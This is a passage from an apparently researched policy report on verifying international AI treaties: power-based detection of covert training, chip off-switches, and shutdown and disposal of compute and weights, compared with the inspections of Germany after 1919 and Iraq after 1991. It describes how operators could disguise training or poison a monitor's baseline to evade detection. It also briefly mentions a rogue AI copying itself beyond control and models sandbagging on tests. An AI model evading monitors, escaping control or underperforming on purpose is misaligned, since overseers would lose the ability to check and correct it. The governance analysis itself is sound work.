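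Inspectors can avoid that problem by using their own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second. They ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their detector sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for previously unseen models. The weight update was especially easy to recognise because its signal is quieter than those of the other stages of training.

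Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training, each of which slowed it by between 28% and 69%. For each disguise, they used a detector trained on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that looked for the update raised that to at least 98%. However, they wrote the rule with the fourth disguise in mind, so its success is little evidence of how well they would detect training under a new disguise.

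In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) built a monitor from recordings of the operator's declared work alone. It raised an alarm at anything that looked different, so Kimpson did not have to anticipate disguises. In tests on an H200 with a similar probe, using 23.4 hours of recordings, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, disguised or not. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

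One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it were typical, a data centre with 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could not investigate each one and would have to look for patterns across many chips.

The method also depends on a good first recording. If inspectors forget to record some permitted activity, the monitor will sound almost constantly whenever the chip does it, so they will soon notice. It is more dangerous if an operator slips a little training into the recording, because the monitor may then treat training as normal and stay silent. Kimpson found that inspectors could expose some, but not all, of these silent failures by running known training as a test. An inspectorate would therefore need to supervise the first recording closely.

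These three studies assume a fairly restrained opponent. In Kimpson's study, the operator controls the software but can't touch the probe and doesn't adapt the disguise to the detector. The model in that study had 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the largest models. Rahman and Tajdari tested up to eight chips together, but nobody has tried any of these detectors on the thousands of chips used in a frontier training run.

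### Measuring a whole data centre

Governments are more likely to accept one meter on the main power supply than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies this option using simulated data. In large training runs, all the chips compute together and then exchange results, roughly once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls at the same rate. That rate drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so the paper uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that tracks a changing frequency over time.

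The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, using a meter that took only two readings a second. Only one of eight ways to hide training worked. In its strongest form, it concealed training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87% of these disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, the disguise also required about two to four times as much computing to get the same result.

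If that held for real data centres, it would be very useful, because even successful cheating would be slow and expensive. But Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a working data centre. Their method detects a regular rhythm, which other work can also produce, and it applies only to training in which the chips run in sync.

A meter is much worse at showing how much work the chips have done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the most hidden work that an operator could fit in without making the electricity bill look suspicious. Two things limit it. The first is energy. If a declared operation might cost anywhere from r₁ to r₂, an operator can do the work at the lower cost, claim the higher one, and spend the difference on hidden operations costing r₃ each. The second is capacity, because hidden work has to fit into the time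 that the declared work leaves free. With h as the share of the chip's capacity that declared work takes up, the limit is the smaller of:

- energy: h × (r₂ − r₁) ÷ r₃, plus an allowance for uncertainty about cooling and idle power
- capacity: (1 − h) × the speed of hidden operations relative to declared ones

On an Nvidia A100, each declared operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the hidden operations that needed the least energy used about 0.51. The worst case comes when declared work takes up 42% of capacity. The energy limit on hidden work is then 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or about 0.90, plus 0.26 for the uncertain overheads, for a total of 1.16. The capacity limit is also 1.16, because hidden work can fill the remaining 58% of capacity with operations that run twice as fast as the declared ones. So the meter could not rule out hidden work equal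 to 116% of everything the chip could do in its declared format.

That is an upper bound, and real schedules might not reach it, though Kimpson and colleagues did construct one that hid 41%. The bound fell to 5.9% when inspectors were assumed to have much more access, including the ability to re-run declared work under the same conditions. If the A100 figure carried over to a data centre with 10,000 H100s, 5.9% would still equal 590 chips, which at their rated speed could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 days. That is the size at which Scher and colleagues would ban training runs. Inspectors could notice the training from its rhythm, but they couldn't rely on total energy to detect it.

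### Designs that nobody has built

Network monitoring and re-running would give inspectors firmer evidence if they worked. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The device computes a hash of the data passing through, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors keep the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Inspectors can later pick a hash at random and require the operator to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility.

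Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. The cable carrying the hashes to the inspectors passes through an optical splitter, which lets the operator see exactly what the inspectors receive. The inspectors can check a random sample of records rather than all of them. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.01% were false, the chance would fall to about 27%.

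Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device is meant to keep the results of a secret training run from leaving the building, but it would not stop the run itself. This assumes that guards or cameras ensure nobody carries the results out by hand. The design also leaves the re-running of calculations to others, which is difficult because AI calculations often come out slightly differently each time, and inspectors have to tell harmless variation from a false record.

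Harack and colleagues would re-run the computations in the neutral, jointly guarded data centre that their scheme requires. The operator would send the original data there, the computers would confirm that it matched the earlier fingerprints, and agreed tests would show whether the work had followed the rules. Inspectors would see only the results. The fingerprints could come from network devices like Cankaya's or from "confidential computing", a security feature of some leading AI chips that lets two parties run a calculation without seeing each other's data.

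Harack and colleagues expect it to take several years before enough chips with new built-in monitoring features are in use. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a Chinese inspector would have trouble confirming that an American chip had no hidden functions, and an American inspector would have the same trouble with a Chinese chip. Harack and colleagues think separate monitoring devices might take only several months to design and install, since these can use older, simpler components, but they say the cost and difficulty of doing so at scale are unknown.

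*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) considers a simpler test, looking for jobs that occupy thousands of chips for many days, and gives it a low rating for use between states. A commercial cloud company can compare many customers, but a government running a secret programme is in effect the only customer and can present one large job as many small ones.

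Even a perfect record of what the chips did wouldn't show whether a model was dangerous. Somebody would have to test for "worrisome" capabilities before the body could pause a run because of them. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could, among the open-ended problems with such tests.

### Checking that there is no second programme

A state could open every declared data centre to inspectors and still run a secret one. Inspectors can't install meters or network taps at a site they haven't found, so they would depend mostly on staff who report violations, staff who contradict each other in interviews, and spies.

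Baker and colleagues count each of these as a full layer of verification, and point out that states could use them almost immediately. Harack and colleagues are more cautious, and consider information from people too unreliable to base an agreement on, though useful alongside technical methods. Their caution seems right for small projects. A frontier data centre needs builders, electricians, suppliers and engineers, any of whom might talk, whereas running a hundred chips in a container might take only a few trusted people. The two approaches therefore tend to fail at the same sites, because those that are hardest to see from above also have the fewest potential whistleblowers.

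Intelligence agencies can search without the other state's consent, but they may not want to reveal how they know something. For example, the US might be certain that China has a secret cluster but be unable to convince Brazil without exposing its sources.

Research bans are even harder to check. Scher and colleagues propose banning research that brings superintelligence closer or makes chip monitoring less effective. A researcher could develop a better training method on paper and test it on a few chips without using an unusual amount of electricity. The proposed agreement relies on interviews, whistleblowers and tracking where researchers work. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include employment tracking, and Scher is a lead author of both. If well-known researchers suddenly left universities and companies, that might suggest a secret project, but it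 would not show what they were working on.

### What happens to a fixed limit

The weaknesses at small sizes matter because a small cluster can complete a large training run if it has enough time. Scher and colleagues would require approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴. Anyone could keep sixteen H100s unmonitored. If those chips ran at 50% of their rated speed and at 8-bit precision, a fast and fairly coarse form of arithmetic, they would reach the approval threshold in about 7.3 days and the ban threshold in about two years.

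Improvements in algorithms would shorten that wait. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then after two years a capability that took 10²⁴ FLOP would take a ninth of that, or about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The same sixteen chips could do that in about 81 days. They would need about 27 days a year later, and about nine the year after that.

| Cluster | What an observer might notice | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to the same capability two years later |
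|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 1,000 H100s | Chillers like those on a hospital | 12 days | 31 hours |
| 100 H100s | A container with ordinary air conditioning | 117 days | 13 days |
| 16 H100s | Two servers in a room | 2 years | 81 days |

These times assume 50% utilisation at every size. Newer chips would be faster. The third row is probably the most worrying for an inspectorate, because a hundred chips would be very hard to find and could reach the banned level in four months even without better algorithms.

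A limit fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore allow more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues expect this and would let the body change the limits. But each reduction would bring smaller clusters under the rules, and those can be hidden in far more places. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as the limit falls. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones would hold up much better, though at growing cost.

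A higher limit would be easier to enforce at first. Two of the other proposals that Scher and colleagues compared would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. Even 100,000 H100s would take about four months to reach that, and a site of that size would be difficult to hide. Scher and colleagues chose a much lower limit because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would need. A higher limit would also only delay the problem. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that took 10²⁷ FLOP would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years.

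The other option is to slow improvements in algorithms, which is one purpose of the research ban. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much a ban would slow them. If inspectors could not enforce the ban, the limit on computing would have to keep falling towards the size of clusters too small for them to find.

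## What engineering studies show about shutdown and disposal

Switching off AI hardware is technically much easier than finding it or working out what it is doing. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates 35 measures that governments could use to halt AI work. Inspecting data centres and restricting the work done there both get the top rating, meaning they face no technological obstacle. Controls built into the chips get the lowest rating because no working prototypes exist. None of the 35 measures involves destroying chips or deleting model weights, so an inspectorate would have to develop its own procedures for both.

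### A running job

A training run is easy to stop and just as easy to restart. When the operator ends the program, the chips go idle almost at once. An inspector with a probe on the power cables would see the electrical pattern of training disappear.

Developers regularly save checkpoints, which contain the half-trained model and everything needed to continue training, so that a fault doesn't ruin months of work. After a pause, a developer can resume from the last checkpoint and lose only the work done since. The developer can also send the checkpoint elsewhere. A trillion weights at one byte each would take just over five minutes to cross a 25-gigabit-per-second connection, the speed above which the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treats separate machines as one cluster. A full checkpoint is larger and might take an hour or two.

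An inspector could therefore certify that a run had stopped at one site, but not that it hadn't resumed at another. The draft would let the agency ask for checkpoints to test, but the developer would keep its own copy. To keep a paused run from resuming elsewhere, inspectors would have to monitor either the site's network connections or every other data centre large enough to continue it.

### A data centre

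An operator shuts down a whole site by turning off the computers and then opening the circuit breakers that supply them. Barnett and colleagues consider this fairly straightforward if the AI is confined to data centres. They also think satellite images and electricity records could confirm that a chip factory had closed. The same evidence should confirm that a large data centre had shut down, because its cooling equipment would stop along with the chips.

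Small amounts of power are harder to interpret. If a data centre normally draws one gigawatt and its meter still shows one megawatt after the shutdown, that power might be running lights, pumps and security systems. But Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply about one kilowatt for each H100-equivalent, so it could also be running a thousand chips, which could do enough computation in about 12 days to reach the limit above which the MIRI drafts ban training. Inspectors would need to go inside, check that the racks had no power, and look for generators and batteries that bypass the meter.

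Inspectors could then put numbered seals on the breakers and leave cameras running. The seals would show if someone had turned the power back on, though they couldn't prevent it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that AI verification should generally aim to detect tampering, as the IAEA does, because tamper-proof equipment is not a realistic goal. With intact seals and continuous recordings, an inspector could certify that the chips at a site had done no work between two dates, which is a much firmer finding than any conclusion about what kind of work they had done.

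The shutdown would last only as long as the owner cooperated. The chips, weights and staff would still be there, and restarting would probably take hours or days. The shutdown could also cut off hospitals or banks that used the same building but had nothing to do with the dangerous work. The September treaty draft calls on governments to avoid keeping AI chips alongside other computers, which would limit this damage.

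None of this works once an AI system has spread beyond data centres. Barnett and colleagues consider the case of a rogue AI, one outside anyone's control. Investigators might trace it through its internet address to a few data centres and switch those off. But if it had copied itself onto home computers, finding every copy could be effectively impossible. They suggest studying last resorts such as shutting down parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulse weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. They are unsure whether these would work, and both would do enormous harm to people in the affected areas.

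### The chips

Crushing a chip is a good basis for a certificate because a chip is a single object that nobody can copy. An inspector who checks the chip's identity and watches it being crushed knows that the owner has one chip fewer. The identity check is the weak point, because an owner could move the serial number from a working chip to a broken or worthless one, hand that over and keep the working chip.

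Inspectors could use cryptography to verify a chip's identity before destroying it, since Nvidia fuses secret keys into each H100 at the factory, according to Ansari. But Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that they do not know whether current chips can protect such keys from someone who has the chip in hand. The test would also fail on dead chips, which are the ones owners most want to scrap. For those, inspectors could open a sample and examine it under a microscope to check that the chips match their labels.

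Some proposed chips would contain microscopic fuses that blow if anyone tampers with the chip, permanently disabling it. An inspectorate might use the same fuses to dispose of chips without removing them from the building. But a blown fuse inside a sealed package is much harder to witness than a chip broken into fragments, and the other side would have to trust the designer's claim that nobody could repair the chip.

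At large sites, the main difficulty would be the number of chips. At one kilowatt each, the one-gigawatt data centre would hold about a million H100-equivalents. Newer chips are more powerful, so the team would have fewer to handle. If each chip drew two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, there would be 500,000.

If the site did hold a million chips, and identifying and crushing each one took a minute, the job would take about 16,700 hours. A hundred stations working eight hours a day could finish in three weeks. Accuracy would be a bigger obstacle than speed, because a count that was 99.9% complete would leave a thousand chips unaccounted for, as many as the stray megawatt could run. Inspectors might not be able to tell whether the owner had hidden those chips or somebody had made a clerical mistake.

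### The weights

An inspector can watch an operator shred a storage drive, but no search could rule out copies of its contents on other drives.

The alternative is a complete record of where the weights have been. If Cankaya and colleagues' network devices had been in place since the first day of training, inspectors could check what data had left the building. They would then have to follow the weights to each data centre that served the model to customers, and trust that nobody had carried out a copy on a drive. This might give inspectors reasonable confidence about a closely guarded future model, but it would not help with models that developers have already trained without such records. Encrypting the weights only moves the problem to the key, which is far smaller and easier to copy.

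Even if every copy of a model disappeared, the developer would still know how to make another. DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Ten thousand H100s running at half their rated speed, in 8-bit arithmetic, could do that much computation in less than five days. The developer would still need the code and training data, but those are also easy to copy. Deletion would therefore gain little time unless the inspection body also controlled the chips.

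A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them. Barnett and colleagues give limits on the release of dangerous models their top rating for feasibility, but warn that once such models have spread, controlling them could become impossible. Researchers are trying to develop models that run only on particular hardware, or that others cannot retrain for dangerous purposes. Barnett and colleagues give both ideas their lowest rating, and neither could change a model that people have already downloaded.

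Published weights also give a head start to anyone who wants a more capable model. The September draft tries to limit this by banning the use of more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep unmonitored, could reach that limit in about 73 days. The rule might restrain a large company, but inspectors would have little chance of catching someone who broke it with two servers at home.

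### Disabling chips from a distance

Some engineers want to build an off switch into the chip itself. An "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip in a shielded building with no internet connection, so Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a chip that stops working unless it keeps receiving permission to run.

Each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits, each controlling an essential part of the chip's work. A circuit would generate a random number, which the chip's owner would send to the holder of the licensing keys, who would sign it to create a licence. The circuit would check the signature and add a fixed amount to its allowance of operations. When the allowance ran out, the circuit would block its part of the chip and the calculations would fail. Because each licence would match only one random number, nobody could reuse it.

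To defeat the lock, an attacker would have to disable most of its circuits without damaging the parts of the chip those circuits control. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up only about 0.5% of an H100. However, Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret private project with around a billion dollars, and stopping a government is a more ambitious goal.

The allowance would also return to zero whenever the chip lost power. Cutting the electricity to a data centre would then prevent the owner from restarting the chips without a new licence, which it does not do today. An inspectorate would no longer depend only on seals and cameras to keep a site closed.

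*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a simpler version of the idea, in which licences act as temporary passwords that unlock a set amount of computing. Once that amount is used, the chip shuts down or slows. Ansari describes a RAND version in which an unlicensed chip would run at 1% of its normal performance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body could issue the licences, which would give it a "pause button" for large training runs. Operators of isolated sites could receive licences on a physical drive.

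The pause would take effect only when current licences expired. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't stop legitimate work. But ten thousand H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, so a developer could finish a banned run on a licence that was still valid when the order came. Shorter licences would give the body faster control but make ordinary users more vulnerable to faults in the licensing system.

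#### How close this is to working

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argue for controls of this kind in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Ansari reports their estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. On that estimate, if companies started at the end of 2026, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. In April 2026 Ansari still classed off-switches as needing research and development, a category for ideas that are plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari warns that chipmaking may spread to more companies and countries over a similar period, which would make it harder to get the controls into every chip.

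A firmware update, which changes the basic software that runs the hardware, might add licences to existing chips. Scher and colleagues point out that an owner could decline to install the update. Inspectors would still have to search for hidden sites before they could disable the chips there remotely.

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes the closest thing to a working version, a much smaller system that puts a gate between a processor and an AI accelerator on an embedded chip. A separate authority encrypts and numbers each approved job. The gate checks the whole job before starting it and never accepts the same one twice. In tests with a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. It added only about ten microseconds to the start of each job.

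Each job is a single multiplication of two tables of numbers, and the model needs 210 jobs for one pass, so the accelerator would soon run out of work if the authority stopped approving them. But El-Hadedy did not design the gate for treaties, and it would not stop a government. The gate fixes where the accelerator reads its data but doesn't check the data itself, so an operator could swap in a different model. Anyone able to reset or reconfigure the chip could also load a new key, and a government would normally have that access to its own hardware.

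Commercial systems track chips but do not disable them. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted. The software began as an optional update and estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

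American law may soon require more tracking of exported chips. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The March version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would require only a way to tell whether exported chips had gone to a forbidden destination, and periodic site visits could satisfy it. It would not require an off-switch, which is a much bigger step.

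#### Who holds the keys

A thief with the licensing keys could issue unlimited licences and make the off-switch useless. If someone destroyed every copy of the keys, all the chips that depended on them would stop permanently, turning a reversible shutdown into disposal. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in widely separated places, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign each licence.

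Requiring several signatures protects against theft but creates a political problem. The chips stop when a licence runs out, so a government whose signature is required can shut them down by refusing to sign. If every licence needed both American and Chinese signatures, either government could shut down the other's data centres. If one signature were enough, each would license its own chips and neither could stop the other. If a larger group decided by majority, no single government could block a licence, but a majority could disable the chips of a country that had broken no rule. Ansari considers this concentration of power the main objection to remote disabling, ahead of any technical problem.

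Nvidia, the largest chip designer, rejects the idea of building off-switches into chips. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that hackers would exploit the switches, and that its chips also run medical scanners and air-traffic systems. It compares the switches to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US government promoted in 1993 and in which researchers soon found serious flaws. Nvidia has a commercial interest in avoiding such controls, and Petrie's openly documented design with shared keys would be less vulnerable than a secret backdoor. But with either design, a single failure could disable many essential services.

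Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that Nvidia published the statement in English and Chinese in August 2025, after Chinese regulators summoned it over suspected tracking features in its H20 chips. If China objects to chips that an American company might be able to locate, it is unlikely to accept American-designed chips that others can switch off unless it holds a share of the keys and can examine the design.

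### How long it would take to start again

Breakout time depends mostly on what the body leaves in place:

| What the body has done | What the country still has | Time before large-scale training could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Paused a run | Working chips and a checkpoint | Minutes to hours |
| Switched off a data centre | Working chips and the weights | Hours to days |
| Withheld licences | Locked chips and the weights | However long it takes to defeat the locks |
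| Destroyed chips but left factories open | Factories and the weights | Perhaps ten months |
| Destroyed chips and closed down the supply chain | Knowledge and the weights | A decade or more, by MIRI's estimate |

The times for a paused run and a switched-off data centre are rough estimates. The ten-month figure comes from a calculation, which Petrie cites, that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles in that time. If production continued at that pace, factories could replace everything destroyed in about ten months. A single country might wait longer, because it would have to compete for the new chips or make its own.

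The country would also need time to train the model. A million H100s at half their rated speed could do 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI drafts, in about 12 days. Training would probably take longer because coordinating that many chips is difficult. Even so, if a country broke the seals on its one-gigawatt data centre, others might have only a few weeks to respond. The drafts allow 36 hours for acknowledging a complaint and five days for explaining it, which would use up more than half of those 12 days, though states could act sooner in an emergency.

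Destroying some of the chips would not help much. If the body destroyed half of them, the same run would take about 23 days. To make the run take a year, the body would have to destroy about 97% of the chips at the site.

Closing AI chip factories would make a bigger difference and be easier to check. Barnett and colleagues outline a worldwide halt to AI chip production, which rival governments could verify for themselves because the factories are large, expensive and fragile. They think a halt might delay dangerous AI by decades, even if people kept their existing chips, but only if it began before the world had enough chips to build such AI. In 2025, they cited a forecast that the supply of AI computing would grow tenfold in two years.

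Scher and colleagues would still keep the chips, partly because governments would be more likely to agree to that, but they admit they may not have found the best balance. With the chips kept, governments would have to be willing to stop a breakout within days or weeks. If the chips and factories were gone, they would have years to negotiate, impose sanctions or change their minds. But they would also have given up most of the benefits of AI, and any country that had secretly kept a few thousand chips would have a much larger advantage over the rest.

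## Commissions imposed after defeat: Germany from 1919 and Iraq from 1991

A chip is easy to crush once its owner hands it over, but destroying it is much harder if the owner wants to keep it. The closest precedents for dealing with an unwilling owner are Germany from 1920 and Iraq from 1991. After each country lost a war, foreign inspectors supervised the destruction of weapons, machinery and factories that its government would have preferred to keep. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, explains that the winners turned to inspection because both wars ended before they had destroyed the other side's forces, and controlling the remaining weapons was an alternative to fighting on.

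### Germany: wide access, little authority

Under the Treaty of Versailles of 1919, Germany had to cut its army to 100,000 men and give up its submarines, military aircraft, tanks and poison gas. Three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control, one each for the army, navy and air force, supervised the disarmament. The treaty articles in the U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control* gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked, with no council vote beforehand. Germany had to hand over any document the inspectors thought necessary, supply the labour for destroying its own weapons and pay the commissions' costs, which came to about 28.8 million gold marks, or nearly $7 million at the time.

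The inspectors had much less power to give orders. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, point out that "control" had its French meaning here, closer to auditing than to command. The German government had to carry out the destruction while the inspectors watched. If it refused, they could only appeal to a conference of Allied ambassadors in Paris, which left major decisions to the heads of the Allied governments.

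The army commission, under the French general Charles Nollet, had 337 officers and about 700 other ranks for a country of some 60 million people. John Morgan, a British general who served on it, thought this far too few. Even so, inspectors made almost 800 visits in six weeks in the autumn of 1924, or about nineteen a day.

They also got rid of a great many weapons. The War Office told Parliament in July 1922 that Germany had surrendered 33,484 guns and gun barrels, 87,377 machine-guns and 4.38 million rifles and carbines (Hansard, 1922). More than 99% of each had been destroyed. The commission believed that only a negligible number of weapons might still be hidden.

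But those percentages compare the weapons destroyed with the weapons surrendered, and nobody knew how many Germany had started with. The commissions had no authority until the treaty came into force in January 1920, fourteen months after the armistice. By then, most of the army had gone home without supervision and hundreds of thousands of weapons had passed to civilians. Germany also claimed to have destroyed much equipment itself, a claim the Allies could no longer check. In September 1922, the Allies were still asking Germany for a list of what it had owned at the armistice.

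Inspectors also had to decide what counted as war material. Morgan asked whether it included a field kitchen, a lorry, or an ingot of gun steel not yet bored into a barrel. Nitrogen compounds could become fertiliser or gunpowder. Francis Bingham, the British general in charge of armaments, admitted that the machines for making sporting rifles and military rifles were practically the same. According to TribLive's *What arms inspections wrought*, German officials took advantage of this by insisting that flamethrowers were for killing insects and that range finders measured the height of clouds.

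### Obstruction at home, rearmament abroad

Inspectors normally visited sites with a German liaison officer. Some of these officers stalled by saying that they needed a superior's permission or by warning that the workers might attack the visitors. Sometimes they failed to turn up, which gave whoever ran the site an excuse to keep the inspectors out. In January 1921 the naval commission complained that obstruction had almost stopped the destruction of war material. Crowds stoned Allied vehicles in two Bavarian towns in 1922, although Bingham described such incidents as exceptional.

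Most of the breaches the Allies recorded before 1923 were missed deadlines. Meanwhile Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926, was preparing it to expand again. The treaty had abolished the General Staff, so he spread its functions among other offices. The inspectors discovered this in 1923 and 1924 and were still arguing about it with the German government when they left.

Germany did some of its most sensitive work in other countries. In March 1922 the army signed a preliminary contract with the aircraft maker Junkers to build planes in the Soviet Union. The German and Soviet armies also discussed flight training, shells and poison gas, and later tanks. The German navy subsidised a design office in The Hague that kept up with advances in submarines. The commissions could go anywhere in Germany, but they had no right to enter sites in the Soviet Union or the Netherlands.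 The Soviet arrangements became public only in 1926.

Burns and Urquidi doubt that paying a foreign company to design weapons broke the treaty. The treaty also put no limit on military spending, and Tanner notes that Germany exploited this by investing heavily in military research. A German officer could therefore comply perfectly with the rules on rifles and still be working towards a much better army.

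After studying research on captured German records, Burns and Urquidi conclude that the inspectors missed no significant breach. This may be right about weapons inside Germany, but it is harder to reconcile with Germany's collaboration with the Soviet Union. Burns and Urquidi admit that the Allies did not know about the early stages of that collaboration. They also concede that people who break treaties may not leave a written record.

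### Britain, France and the end of inspections

The Allies mostly agreed on what Germany had failed to do, but not on why. At a conference in San Remo in April 1920, the British and Italian prime ministers argued that the German government was sincere and was struggling to control a country in chaos. Alexandre Millerand, the French premier, thought that the Germans had always lied and would keep lying. Germany needed more time if the British and Italians were right, but more time would help it rearm if Millerand was.

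The inspectors disagreed too, so they could not settle the question. Bingham reported that summer that he could find hardly any definite violation of the disarmament clauses, while the officers inspecting fortifications thought the Germans were deliberately delaying. The French military adviser, Marshal Foch, proposed a statement accusing Germany of "bad faith", but the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, had the wording changed to "lack of goodwill".

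Germany complied best when the Allies acted together. In May 1921 they jointly threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, and by the autumn Germany had carried out most of the military terms. In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, but over unpaid reparations and without British support. Germany then refused to deal with French or Belgian inspectors. Only three inspections took place that year, and regular work did not resume until September 1924, a longer interruption than any German liaison officer had caused.

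The inspection of 1924 found that most of the breaches listed two years earlier remained, along with many new ones. In response, the Allies kept their troops in the northern Rhineland beyond the planned date of January 1925 and told Germany what it had to do before they would leave. This worked fairly well. In October 1925 the arms company Krupp at last began to demolish its big gunmaking plant, and the troops left that winter.

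By then the Allies wanted better relations with Germany more than they wanted complete disarmament. Britain was impatient to end the inspections, and Germany joined the League of Nations in September 1926, which made it awkward to keep treating the country as a defeated enemy. In December the Allies agreed to withdraw the army commission, although two issues were still open, and it closed on 31 January 1927. About 200 officers had been living at German expense, each with a car and a German chauffeur, according to Time's *Momentous Transition*, and many Germans had found this humiliating.

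The League had the right to continue inspections but never carried one out. It received the commission's final report in July 1927 and archived it. In November 1933, with Hitler in power, a British member of parliament asked whether the government would publish the report. According to Hansard (1933), the minister, Anthony Eden, replied that this was a matter for the League. Sixteen months later Hitler reintroduced conscription and announced that Germany would ignore the limits on its air force.

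The Allies had also weakened their own case by presenting German disarmament in the treaty as the first step towards general disarmament, which never happened. Burns and Urquidi think this failure gave Germany a strong moral argument and prepared British and American opinion to accept German rearmament. Tanner concludes more generally that because the controls winners force on losers are coercive, they do not turn into lasting agreements.

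### Iraq: destroy, remove or render harmless

The UN Security Council passed Resolution 687 in April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait. As a condition of the ceasefire, Iraq had to accept the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless" of its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and the factories and laboratories used to develop and make them. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) for this work and gave the IAEA responsibility for dealing with Iraq's nuclear programme. The IAEA set up a special Action Team with far wider access than its ordinary inspectors had.

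The three methods suited different items. Inspectors had nerve agents burned or chemically broken down. They removed highly enriched uranium from Iraq, and the last consignment left on 12 February 1994, according to vLex. Some structures were easier to make useless than to demolish, so the Action Team had an explosives-testing bunker filled with concrete.

UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999) describes a three-step system in which Iraq would disclose everything, UNSCOM would check the disclosure, and the destruction would then take place under UNSCOM's supervision. The Security Council would not lift its ban on Iraqi oil exports until it was satisfied. American and British aircraft were also close enough to strike Iraq, and did so several times in the following years.

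UNSCOM could decide for itself which equipment had to be disposed of, a power that the commissions in Germany lacked. In early 1992 Iraq refused to destroy machines for making missiles and argued that it could use them for civilian work. The Security Council backed the inspectors, and Iraq gave way within weeks. This is one of the closest historical parallels to an inspector ordering a company to scrap its processors.

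Between 1992 and 1994, about 100 experts from 23 countries supervised the destruction of more than 480,000 litres of chemical agents and 28,000 munitions, according to vLex's *Nearly half a million liters of chemical warfare agents destroyed*. The Commonwealth Institute gives a later total of more than 38,500 chemical munitions, some of them empty, and also counts 16 buildings for nuclear weapons work and 11 for making missiles.

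### What the inspectors missed

Iraq later admitted that in 1991 it had decided to declare only some of its weapons. It declared 48 operational missiles and hid another 85, according to a table by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). It declared none of its biological weapons. In the summer of 1991, it secretly destroyed most of the hidden weapons, but did not tell UNSCOM until March 1992.

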